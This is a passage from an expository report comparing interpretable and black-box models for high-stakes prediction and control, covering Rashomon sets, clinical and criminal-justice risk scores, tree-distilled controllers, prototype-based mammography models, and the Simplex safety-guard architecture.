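2. Models then do worse on new cases than on the training data, because they have partly fitted accidents.
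3. The analyst notices this by holding back some of the data for testing, and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is near-best, because each step up in complexity adds bad models faster than good ones.

The experiments support most of this path. When Semenova and colleagues randomly flipped labels in four datasets, the tree depth that performed best on held-out data fell. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees or more variables. For 12 datasets, they flipped up to a quarter of the labels and listed every near-best tree up to a certain depth. On average, the number of these trees grew with the noise. Datasets that were already noisy, including one on reoffending, had larger Rashomon sets than clean ones. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large sets rests mostly on experiments like these,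 not on tight theoretical bounds.

In the boiler table, the accuracy gap between the simple rule and the best rule closes because the best rule has become almost useless. No authority would accept a protection system that is wrong 40% of the time, even if people could read it. The theory is therefore strongest for predictions that nobody can make well, such as whether a person will be arrested or a cable will fail next year. Such predictions can still help decide whom to treat or what to inspect first, but they are unlike the functions for which aviation allows at most one failure in a billion hours.

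### Where the argument can fail

As Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, readable models are not actually scattered at random through a larger class, so they could all lie far from the good models. Ruling this out requires two further assumptions. First, every near-best complex model must have a simple model whose outputs differ from its own by at most some small amount δ. Second, the loss must change by at most a constant K times the difference in outputs. The simple model's loss is then at most Kδ higher than the complex model's.

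The smallest achievable δ depends on the number of features. With one feature, a staircase of N steps can follow any risk curve between 0 and 1 to within 1/(2N), so ten steps keep the error within 0.05. With d features, the steps become boxes, and for reasonably smooth functions on a fixed grid, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that error takes twice as many boxes for one feature, 32 times as many for five and about a million times as many for 20. Additive models avoid this growth, but only by assuming that most features act separately.

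Nobody can check directly whether a simple model will be near-best on future cases, because the data isn't available yet. If several standard methods score about the same, that is an indirect sign that one will be. Semenova and colleagues suggest running those methods first, since they are easy to run, and searching for a readable model if the scores are close. In all 52 public datasets they tried, they also found that as models become more complex, the training error first falls while the Rashomon ratio stays level or grows. Then the error levels off and the ratio drops. The turning point is often a good place to stop adding complexity.

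Even if a good simple model exists, an exact search can take too long to find it. But Rudin reports that the program CORELS took less than a minute to find a provably best rule list for a dataset on reoffending. In 2025 she wrote that exact programs can find accurate sparse trees within minutes even for large datasets, a more optimistic view than Upadhya and Cohen's. Their views may differ partly because they count different sizes as large and consider datasets with different numbers of features.

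Simple models may not match neural networks where the data has little noise. Rudin accepts this, and says it is why neural networks dominate vision and language while making little difference on noisy problems. But a table with meaningful columns can also be free of noise. The lookup table behind the collision-avoidance networks, for example, has one definite answer for each situation. Much engineering data has little or no noise, so evidence from hospitals and courts doesn't show that a simple model would do equally well on it.

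### Predicting illness

Medicine has the most systematic evidence. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered studies that used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome for individual patients, excluding those that made predictions from images or signals. The machine learning methods were mainly decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees), neural networks and support vector machines. The search found 927 articles from January 2016 to August 2017, of which 71 were included. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 possible predictors.

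The methods were compared by AUC on the scale ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), because AUC cannot go above 1. The last column of the table converts the average difference back to AUC, assuming regression has an AUC of 0.80.

| Comparisons | Number | Advantage of machine learning | 95% interval | AUC of machine learning if regression has 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 | 0.80 |
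| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0.85 |
| All | 282 | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 | 0.84 |

A comparison counted as low-risk only if it passed five checks, including that both methods started from the same predictors and were tested properly. Testing was the most common problem. In 48 of the 71 studies, the testing procedure was unclear or possibly biased for at least one model, often because the researchers seemed to have tuned the model on all the data, including the patients later used to test it. A flexible method can gain more from this mistake than a rigid one, which may be why machine learning looked better in the weaker comparisons.

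The review is good evidence against a large, general advantage for machine learning in this kind of work. It doesn't show that the methods are equal, since the interval for the best comparisons allows a true difference of about 0.03 in either direction at an AUC of 0.80. It also provides little evidence about deep networks, because 22 of the 26 studies that used neural networks used only one hidden layer. Its support for interpretable models as a group is mixed, because single decision trees did worse than the other machine-learning methods. Rudin could reply that greedy software builds poor trees, but the review didn't test trees built by exact methods.

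Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, think the explanation lies in the data. Clinical tables are usually small and noisy, with few predictors, and the predictors often have a roughly linear relationship with the outcome. These conditions suit regression. Complex methods need more patients, and Hu and colleagues cite a study in which a random forest could need more than 20 times as many events per predictor as regression, where an event is a patient who has the outcome, such as a death. On their account, a hospital system with millions of complete records might see an advantage from complex methods that a study of 1,250 patients would miss.

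Later reviews of single conditions have conflicting results. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from having a clot removed. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine-learning models averaged 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, on a complication of stomach-cancer surgery, reports the opposite order in tests on outside patients, with 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression. But those figures come from only two machine-learning studies and four regression studies, and the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.09). In both reviews, the averages for the two kinds of model also come from different groups of patients, so they are weaker evidence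 than comparisons within one study. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* reports poor methods in much of the cancer literature, and cites a review of breast-cancer survival in which machine learning brought a negligible improvement.

### Three rules and a commercial risk score

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, the commercial score for reoffending mentioned earlier, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS produced a list of three rules from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

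- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, it and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms on the Florida data.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result independently in 2018. On about 7,000 defendants from the same county, COMPAS was correct about 65% of the time, compared with about 67% for a linear model that used only age and number of previous convictions.

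COMPAS is secret but probably not complicated. Rudin says that experts designed it by hand, without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that people could interpret it if the company published it. Matching its accuracy therefore shows that a tiny model can do as well as an expensive product, but not that it can do as well as the best complex model. Rudin bases that further claim on two other studies, which directly compared interpretable methods with standard machine learning and found roughly equal accuracy across many definitions of reoffending. All these methods get about a third of their predictions wrong, as the theory would lead one to expect for a problem with a large Rashomon set.

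Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors, an advantage that tests on clean data don't measure. Court staff enter the COMPAS factors by hand. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. With three entries, the figure is about 3%. Some errors wouldn't change the score, but Rudin reports that typing mistakes have sometimes determined whether a person got bail.

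### Manholes and credit scores

Rudin came to her view through a project that began in 2007 to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The records included dispatchers' free-text notes and details of cables installed in the 1880s. With the data held fixed, the methods her team tried differed by at most 1%, and boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. Better data did improve the predictions. The team could show a regression model to the power company's engineers, who spotted errors in the dataset and false assumptions about where it came from. The team corrected these and refitted the model. At the end of this process, the most accurate models were sparse.

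If this is typical, interpretability can raise accuracy. But we have only Rudin's account of her own project, and no other team tried black-box models on the same records. Engineers might have found some of the same errors by checking unusual records or the model's worst mistakes.

Similar results come from credit scoring, where people have money at stake. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scores at the company Fair Isaac, described his own experience in a reply to Breiman's 2001 article. His models performed equally well on test data with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception. In 2018 the same company, by then called FICO, ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models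 did just as well as black boxes on the data, and an additive model by a team that included her won a special prize.

### Benchmarks and pretrained models

Single projects like these can give a biased picture, since people tend to publish the cases that support their position. Benchmarks reduce this problem by running many methods on the same public datasets. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all the methods the same way, which took 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This agrees with the pneumonia study in the previous section, where an additive model matched two methods that combine many trees.

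TabArena, a benchmark that Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker and colleagues started in the same year, is less encouraging for simple models. Its organisers selected 51 datasets from more than a thousand. Boosted trees did well, and neural networks matched them when the organisers allowed more computing time and combined several networks. Boosted additive models beat linear models but did worse than the best complex methods.

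The newest competitors are pretrained tabular models. TabPFN, whose second version Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2025, is a transformer trained on millions of artificial datasets. Given a new table of rows with known answers, it predicts the answers for other rows within seconds, without further training. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it beat boosted trees that had been tuned for hours. This result counts against the argument that simple models are the safest choice for small datasets.

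Whether this reopens the gap depends on how much the methods differ in accuracy, which rankings tend to hide. TabArena uses a chess-style rating, so a method that always wins by 0.001 rates as highly as one that always wins by 0.1. Hollmann and colleagues rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. TabPFN then averaged 0.94, and CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, averaged 0.75 with its standard settings. On a dataset where the best and worst methods had AUCs of 0.82 and 0.80, a difference of 0.19 on this scale would be less than 0.004 in AUC.

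Complex models probably have a small average advantage on general collections of tabular data, and a larger one on some datasets. On noisy clinical or criminal data, the advantage is often too small to detect. A developer can measure it for a particular function by fitting both a complex and a simple model. Rudin recommends using black boxes this way, to learn what level of performance is possible.

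TabPFN would also be harder to certify than an ordinary network. Its prediction for a new case depends on both its weights and the whole table of examples supplied with that case, so an assessor would have to consider both.

### Rare cases and average scores

Safety engineers care more about particular failures than averages, and nearly all the evidence above consists of averages. Suppose that in the boiler example, low pressure with both valves stuck makes up one record in 1,000 instead of one in eight. Ignoring the valves then lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even without noise. The pressure-only rule is well within a one-point margin, but it misses all of these dangerous cases.

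A neural network with the same average accuracy might miss them too. Both kinds of model need a separate requirement for the dangerous combination and enough test cases to check it. By the 3/T rule, showing a miss rate below 1% takes 300 such cases without a miss. Finding that many would take about 300,000 ordinary records, unless engineers created the cases on purpose.

A readable rule helps here because an engineer can see at once that it omits the valves. A large Rashomon set also helps. It contains many models nearly as accurate as the best, so the developer can choose one that also classifies stuck valves as dangerous, or one whose output never falls as pressure rises, with little loss in average accuracy.

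But the same abundance means that equally accurate models can treat the same case differently. Semenova and colleagues give an upper limit on how often the predictions of near-best models differ, averaged over all pairs:

2e(1 − e) + 2θ,

where e is the best model's error rate plus the margin θ. With a margin of one point, the limit is 48% of cases if the best model is wrong 35% of the time, as with reoffending, and 8% if it is wrong 2% of the time. These are limits and not measurements, so real models may agree far more often. Still, a developer who picks one near-best model arbitrarily may be deciding which patients or defendants it gets wrong.

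AUC measures only whether a model ranks cases in the right order, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged. But a hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 5% would then send home patients whose true risk is almost 10%. Christodoulou and colleagues found that 56 of the 71 studies they reviewed did not address whether predicted risks matched actual ones. The finding that regression and machine learning perform alike therefore applies to ranking, and much less is known about whether either gives risks that a doctor can rely on.

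### Who did the extra work

Another objection is that interpretable models do well because experts put more effort into them. Rudin agrees that they take more effort, since someone has to decide what makes a model interpretable in the field concerned, construct meaningful features and solve a harder computational problem. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand before turning to software. Hu and colleagues make the same point about ordinary regression, where researchers must themselves look for curved relationships and interactions between predictors, while many machine-learning methods find them automatically.

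If experts spend a year preparing features and then give them to both a simple model and a complex one, equal scores show only that the complex model could extract nothing more from those features, not that the simple model would have matched a network trained on the raw records. In the manhole project, the sparse models that did best came at the end of such a process, and a fair test would have given a black box the same corrected data.

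Comparisons can also favour complex models when researchers put more effort into tuning them. Rudin says that journals often reject papers that report little or no improvement, which encourages researchers to tune their own new method carefully and the simpler methods they compare it with badly. The clinical review is consistent with this, since machine learning's advantage disappeared in the comparisons with a low risk of bias. Kruschel and colleagues avoided much of the problem by tuning all their methods in the same way.

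The cost of expert time is a weaker objection for a critical function than for, say, advertising. A developer must already pay for requirements, reviews and tests, and Rudin argues that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model would. The time may also be useful because the engineers who construct the features have to work out what each one means, which an assessor will ask about anyway.

Rudin has proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box when an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduced a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. An authority could then judge whether the black box's extra accuracy is worth the extra difficulty of assurance. But a company that wants to sell a network has little reason to work hard on an interpretable model, so the authority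 would also have to check how much effort the company had put into one.

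## Accuracy in control and perception

When a model makes predictions from a table, each mistake affects only one case. A controller's actions change the situation it faces next, so one poor action can lead to states in which it performs even worse. Accuracy on separate examples is therefore a weak guide to how well a controller works, and engineers have to test it in a *closed loop*, where a real or simulated system responds to every action.

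### Copying a network into a tree

Programs that build decision trees need correct answers to learn from, but control problems rarely come with them. VIPER, the method introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), gets these answers from a neural network that has already learned the task.

1. Run the network in a simulator, record each state and the action the network chose, and fit a tree to these examples.
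2. Let the tree take control. Its mistakes lead to states that the network would never have reached. Record what the network would have done in each of them.
3. Add these examples to the collection, fit a new tree, and repeat.
4. Keep the tree that performs best.

An older method called DAGGER already worked this way. VIPER also considers how much each decision matters. The network can supply an estimate of the total future reward after each possible action, and VIPER gives each state the weight

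(reward expected from the network's action) − (reward expected from the worst action).

Suppose a game-playing controller estimates that its best move in some state will earn a reward of 10. If the worst move would earn 9, the state has a weight of 1. If the worst move would earn 0, the weight is 10, and the state is ten times as likely to appear in the sample that trains the tree.

Without these weights, a copy can agree with the network almost everywhere and still fail. Bastani and his colleagues describe a corridor in which one copy makes the same choice as the network in every state but one, yet gets no reward because that state is where it should turn towards the goal. Another copy disagrees with the network almost everywhere but gets nearly the full reward by walking to a different exit.

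The table shows how the trees compared with their networks. Nodes are the tree's questions and its final answers.

| Simulated task | Nodes in the tree | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 (the maximum) | 200 |
| Simplified Pong, against a wall | 31 | 250 (the maximum) | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (the maximum) | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a running robot | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 |

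DAGGER needed a decision tree with 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER. Even VIPER's trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

The half-cheetah tree earned about 4% less reward than the network it copied, and it is too large for a person to read easily. At a minute per node, a reviewer would need about four weeks of full-time work to go through it once. A computer can still check a tree of that size leaf by leaf, as described earlier, so copying a network into a tree can make a controller easier to verify even when it doesn't make it easier to understand.

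Copying can also add faults. The simplified Pong tree scored perfectly in 50 test games, but a verifier found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, though Bastani and colleagues had no way to tell whether it failed in others. They found the bad action in the tree and added one question at the top to prevent it. The verifier then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, given the assumed physics and range of ball speeds. The tree was simple enough for a verifier to find a fault that the test games had missed, and for an engineer to repair it in one place.

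The pole-balancing controllers had a different weakness. Neither the tree nor the network was stable in the engineer's sense of settling at its target, because their reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. Changing the type of model would not have added the missing requirement. The team got a provably stable tree by having it copy a conventional control method instead of a network.

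### A power grid

Two 2026 studies tested readable controllers for infrastructure. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) used a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The controller can reroute power by reconnecting equipment inside a substation, and has 219 actions to choose from. They trained a network by reinforcement learning and recorded the network's choices whenever a line carried more than 85% of its limit. They then fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves, and a random forest of 100 larger trees, to those choices.

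Each of the 100 test episodes lasted up to three weeks of simulated time and ended early if the grid failed.

| Controller | Nodes | Episodes completed | Average time before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 3 | 5.5 days |
| Network | – | 37 | 13.5 days |
| Single tree | 199 | 59 | 16.4 days |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 59 | 16.4 days |

The forest's extra 190,000 nodes brought no benefit. The tree also lasted longer than the network it copied, but this is weak evidence that trees can match good networks, because the training measurements suggest the network had not finished learning. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the network chose partly at random among actions it rated similarly, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. If that explains some of the gap, engineers could close that part by making the network always take its top-rated action.

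The tree failed to complete 41 of the 100 episodes. In one episode that it did complete, it briefly loaded a power line to more than 1.2 times the line's limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so the episode counts as a success in the table, but a grid operator would see a reduced safety margin.

Anyone who reads the tree can see a possible weakness. Its first splits depend on which equipment is connected where, while the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded. One branch of the tree sends about 90% of the examples to the same action. Operators are familiar with rules based on connections, but such a rule may treat two situations with the same connections and different loads alike. Dmitruka and Freivalds raise this concern and say that a real system would need hard limits on its actions and a conservative fallback.

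### Bridge maintenance

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (Moayyedi and Yang, 2026) first uses an artificial problem to test what decision trees can represent. The problem has 10,000 points, each with two features, in four classes with curved, slanting boundaries. An ordinary tree compares one feature with a threshold at each split, so it can only approximate a slanting line with a staircase of small steps. An *oblique* tree compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so it can make a slanting cut.

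Conventional programs, limited to trees with 16 leaves, classified 57% of new points correctly with an ordinary tree and 60% with an oblique one. A small neural network got 98% right. The two researchers closed most of this gap by changing how they trained the oblique tree. A normal split sends each case left or right, so a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing and gives calculus no slope to follow. They replaced it with a soft split that sends a share

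1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

of each case to the right, where z is the weighted sum minus the threshold. At T = 1, a case with z = 0.5 goes 62% to the right. At T = 0.01 virtually all of it does. By lowering T during training, they ended with a tree whose splits they could make sharp with almost no loss. It got 92% right, but with 63 splits, each combining both features, it was not easy to read.

On the bridge problem itself, a much smaller tree was enough. Inspectors record what share of a steel girder is in each of four conditions, from best to worst. Each year the controller chooses between doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement, and tries to minimise the cost of the work plus the expected cost of failures over 200 years. After training and pruning, the tree had one split:

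repair if 5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ ≤ 3.88, otherwise carry out maintenance,

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares in the best and second-best conditions. In effect, the rule orders a repair when less than about 70% of the girder is in the best condition.

This rule cost an average of 1,594 units per girder element, 3.5% more than the 1,541 for a neural network with 4,745 parameters. Some of that difference may be chance, since each average has a standard error of at least 20 units. In a separate comparison, the one-split tree cost 1,591, while readable rules produced by two conventional methods cost 1,759 and 2,133.

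The formula also shows that the tree never selects rehabilitation or replacement, even if the whole girder is in the worst condition. Moayyedi and Yang manually added a rule that an agency might require, which selects rehabilitation when more than 10% of the girder is in that condition. The average cost fell to 1,561. They warn that no agency should adopt the policies as they are, because the policies depend on assumed costs and rates of decay.

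### Linear controllers

Like trees, linear controllers are simple and have done well. In 2018 Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht trained linear controllers on the standard simulated walking and running tasks. Each motor command was a weighted sum of the robot's measured positions and speeds. The half-cheetah robot has 17 measurements and six motors, so its controller had 102 weights. These controllers competed with the best networks of the time on tasks that the field had treated as a test of deep learning.

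Networks have since overtaken linear controllers. Newer training methods reached much higher scores on the half-cheetah, and researchers moved on to real robots on rough ground. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues reported that a four-legged robot with a neural controller had completed a hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people. The controller combined feedback from the robot's legs with a map of the terrain from its sensors. Linear controllers still have uses. In 2020 Kartik Paigwar and colleagues used one to help a four-legged robot climb slopes, but it only adjusted a walking pattern that engineers had designed.

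All these simple controllers take a few meaningful numbers as input. The network that the Atari Pong tree was trained to imitate plays from screen images, but the tree needs the position and speed of the ball, which other software has to extract first. Bastani and his colleagues consider this arrangement reasonable for safety-critical systems. Extracting those numbers is easy in Pong, but it is most of the difficulty for a car or an aircraft that relies on vision.

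### Readable last stages for images

Unlike a column in a table, a pixel has no fixed meaning. The same pixel may show a runway in one photograph and grass in the next, so a rule about that pixel is useless. Researchers who want readable image models therefore usually keep a deep network to turn pixels into meaningful features, and make only the last stage simple.

A *prototype network* compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2019. A convolutional network turns the image into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers for each square. Each prototype is also such a list, taken from a patch of a real training image. For every prototype, the model finds the closest square and calculates a similarity from the distance d between the two lists:

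similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last stage multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a breast scan might have a similarity of 3.0 to a mass with spiky edges, which counts towards cancer with a weight of 1, and 0.4 to a smooth mass, with a weight of −0.5. The score for cancer is then 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the doctor can see both patches that produced it. On bird photographs, the method was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same structure.

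A *concept bottleneck* uses named features instead of example patches. In the version that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published in 2020, a network examines a knee X-ray and scores concepts such as bone spurs. A simple model then predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores. A doctor who sees that the network has wrongly reported a bone spur can correct the score and get a new prediction. Somebody has to label the concepts in the training images, which can be expensive.

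In both designs, the deep network does nearly all the computation. A reviewer can confirm that spiky edges count towards cancer, but can't tell why the network gave one patch a similarity of 3.0 and another 0.4. The argument's second premise, that nobody can review a trained network's design, still applies to the part that finds the edges.

### Whether prototypes and concepts mean what they seem to

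Prototypes look convincing because a person can see the resemblance between two patches, but the network may have matched them for another reason. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues altered bird photographs too slightly for people to notice, and the prototypes then matched unrelated parts of the picture. Ordinary image compression also affected the similarity scores. In 2022 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested several kinds of visual explanation, including prototypes, on people. Participants who saw an explanation tended to believe the model's answer even when it was wrong, and they could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

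Training can reduce the problem. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes a prototype network by Alina Barnett and colleagues that separated benign from malignant breast masses with an AUC of 0.84. Its training used images on which experts had marked the medically relevant regions, and penalised any prototype that responded elsewhere. The penalty makes a prototype less likely to depend on a label in the corner of the scan, though it may still match the right region for the wrong reason.

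Concept scores can carry hidden information. Scores of 0.31 and 0.34 for "bone spur" look much the same to a doctor, but the last stage can use the difference if it correlates with something else in the image. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and had to classify other digits as odd or even. The correct value of both concepts is zero for all those digits, so the last stage should have done no better than chance. It did better because the scores also carried other information about the digits. Rounding every score to yes or no would block most of this leakage, but could reduce accuracy.

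### Mammography

Breast screening provides the most direct comparison between a deep model and a more readable version of it. The deep model, Mirai, is a convolutional network followed by a transformer. It uses the four standard mammogram views to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years.

In *AsymMirai* (2024), Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, including Rudin, tested Mirai by replacing the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai then consistently reported a low risk, even when the images showed a lesion that needed treatment, so it must rely heavily on differences between the two breasts. Their model, AsymMirai, keeps Mirai's convolutional network but replaces the transformer with a direct comparison of left and right. It finds the area with the greatest difference in each kind of view, averages the two differences to get a score, and draws a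 box around each area.

| Cancer within | AUC of AsymMirai | AUC of Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

AsymMirai's loss of accuracy relative to Mirai is unlikely to be chance. Both models scored the same women, and the tests that compare them directly give p-values of 0.002 or less for every period, although the paper describes their performance as similar and notes that their confidence intervals overlap. AsymMirai also accounts for only about half of the variation in Mirai's scores, as the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.7.

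The boxes can help a radiologist spot a bad prediction. *AsymMirai* shows three women who had moderate or high scores but did not develop cancer. For one woman, the technician had left an implant out of one view. For another, poor positioning had made the breasts look different, and for the third, harmless calcium deposits caused the score. Mirai handled the implant correctly but also gave the other two women high scores, without showing why.

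AsymMirai's three-year AUC rose to 0.92 when the model put its box in nearly the same place at successive screenings. The analysis covers 183 women, and only five in the larger group with consistent boxes developed cancer, so a few different outcomes could have changed the AUC considerably.

AsymMirai also inherits a weakness from Mirai's convolutional network, whose training data included few African American women. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.63 for African American women and 0.73 for white women, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 for Mirai. Reading AsymMirai's last stage could not have revealed this weakness, which the researchers found by comparing groups of patients.

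In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on 821,326 mammograms and put it into both Mirai and AsymMirai. On patients from Boston, this raised AsymMirai's AUC by 26% to 36%. Some of that improvement may reflect training on data from the same hospital. The rest came from a better deep network, which nobody can read. Mirai scored 0.87 on these patients with its original network and 0.85 with the new one. Ghosh and colleagues describe the results as interpretable, but they rely on post-hoc methods, including a version of SHAP, to connect the scores to sentences in a radiologist's report.

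Other researchers have built the finding about left-right differences back into a deep model. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) compares the two breasts much as AsymMirai does, and also tracks the differences from one screening to the next. For breast ultrasound, *MedFormer-UR* (2026) added prototypes and uncertainty estimates to a transformer, and accuracy rose from 80.0% to 89.3%. A readable last stage therefore need not reduce accuracy. However, the comparison is only with the unmodified transformer, and it does not separate the effect of the prototypes from that of the uncertainty estimates.

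### Roads and runways

No shallow model comes near today's deep networks at detecting objects in road scenes. Before deep learning, engineers designed features by hand, such as the directions of edges in each part of the image, and trained a simple classifier on them. As late as 2015, Shanshan Zhang, Rodrigo Benenson and Bernt Schiele got competitive results on a standard pedestrian benchmark with boosted trees and hand-designed features. Their detector missed about 18% of pedestrians, averaged over a standard range of false-alarm rates. Within about a year, detectors using deep networks missed fewer than 10% on the same measure.

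The gap in accuracy between deep and older detectors was larger for general objects than for pedestrians. On a benchmark with 20 classes, the best-known older method had an average precision of about 34%, and an early deep detector reached 58% in 2014. The shallow pedestrian detectors weren't readable either, because they summed the outputs of thousands of small decision trees. Returning to them would reduce accuracy without giving an assessor a design to review.

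Runways are easier because they have straight edges and standard markings, and the software can use navigation data to work out roughly where to look. Engineers have long written programs that find such lines without machine learning. But there seems to be no published test in which a readable method comes close to a deep network's accuracy across runway approaches as varied as those described earlier. Shadows, worn paint and nearby roads also produce straight lines, and each needs another hand-written exception.

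### Counting missed cancers

Insisting on a readable model does harm if it misses people whom a neural network would have found. Suppose two models have the same rate of false alarms, but among 1,000 women with breast cancer, the network finds 90% of the cancers and the readable model finds 87%. The readable model would miss 30 more cancers.

Now suppose there is a chance p that the opaque model has a hidden fault, such as a dependence on one make of scanner, that cuts detection to 60%. It then finds on average

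900(1 − p) + 600p = 900 − 300p

cancers. This equals the readable model's 870 when p is 0.1, so the readable model finds more on average if the chance of the fault is above 10%. A worse fault lowers the break-even point. If detection would fall to 30%, the point is 5%, and if it would fall only to 80%, the point is 30%.

The readable model could also have a hidden fault. If the chance is q and the fault would again cut detection to 60%, the break-even point becomes

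p = 0.1 + 0.9q.

If q is 20%, the opaque model is better unless its own chance of a fault exceeds 28%. The argument for the readable model therefore depends on how much reading the model reduces the chance of a fault. A model like AsymMirai shares its deep network with the opaque alternative, so it may have most of the same faults.

Opacity makes p hard to estimate, because nobody can inspect the design for the fault. Mirai's results at other hospitals offer some guidance. Researchers usually measure Mirai with the C-index, which resembles the AUC but accounts for when each cancer appears. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, its C-index was between 0.76 and 0.81 in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports only 0.63 for women in Mexico. The C-index there was 0.55 on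 one make of machine and 0.63 on another, though the intervals overlap widely. Mirai had earlier done well at seven hospitals, so a crude count gives one poor result in eight, close to the break-even point in the example. But these hospitals are not a random sample, and a low C-index isn't the same as a detection rate of 60%.

A hospital can learn more from a test on its own patients. Suppose it runs the hypothetical opaque model on scans from 20 women known to have cancer, and accepts the model if it finds at least 17 of the cancers. A sound model would pass about 87% of the time and a faulty one about 1.6%. Even if the hospital had put the chance of a fault at 50% before the test, a pass would lower it to below 2%. Hospitals already do similar local checks. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, researchers used 114,229 of their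 own past mammograms to set the threshold for Mirai before using it to select patients for a study.

Such a test can't find a fault that appears later, for instance when the hospital buys a new scanner. It may also miss a fault that affects few women. If a fault cuts the opaque model's detection rate from 90% to 60% for one woman in 20, the model still finds 885 of the 1,000 cancers, more than the readable model. A hospital that compares only the totals would choose the opaque model and leave those women worse off.

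Aviation authorities require a critical function to keep its failures below a fixed limit, rather than comparing the average performance of different models. A decision tree that meets the limit can therefore qualify even if a neural network would do better.

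## Certifying a simple guard around an opaque network

A developer who wants a network's performance may not have to show that the network itself is safe. The network can propose actions while a simple, separately certified component keeps the system within safe limits. This is the main alternative to replacing the network with a simpler model. The part responsible for safety should still be simple enough to review, but a network that nobody can read handles everything else.

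### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the standard design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It works as follows.

1. A complex controller, which could be a neural network, proposes an action at each step.
2. A backup controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify.
3. Engineers calculate the *recoverable set*, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the system within its safety limits from then on.
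4. A switch accepts the proposed action only if the system will still be in the recoverable set at the next check. Otherwise the backup takes over.

If the system starts in the recoverable set, it stays safe whatever the complex controller does, because the backup always takes over while it can still keep the system safe. Nobody has to prove anything about the complex controller, but the safety proof relies on the calculated set, the switch and the measurements of the system's state.

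To find a recoverable set, engineers often look for a quantity V that never rises while the backup is in control, just as the energy of a swing with friction never rises unless something pushes it. If every state with V below some level is within the safety limits, those states form a recoverable set.

Sha's example from practice was the Boeing 777, which had new flight-control software and a backup based on the older 747's.

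### A guard that brakes

Suppose a network drives a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup simply brakes as hard as it can. The car can stop in time if the gap is larger than the reaction distance plus the stopping distance:

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², d is 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres.

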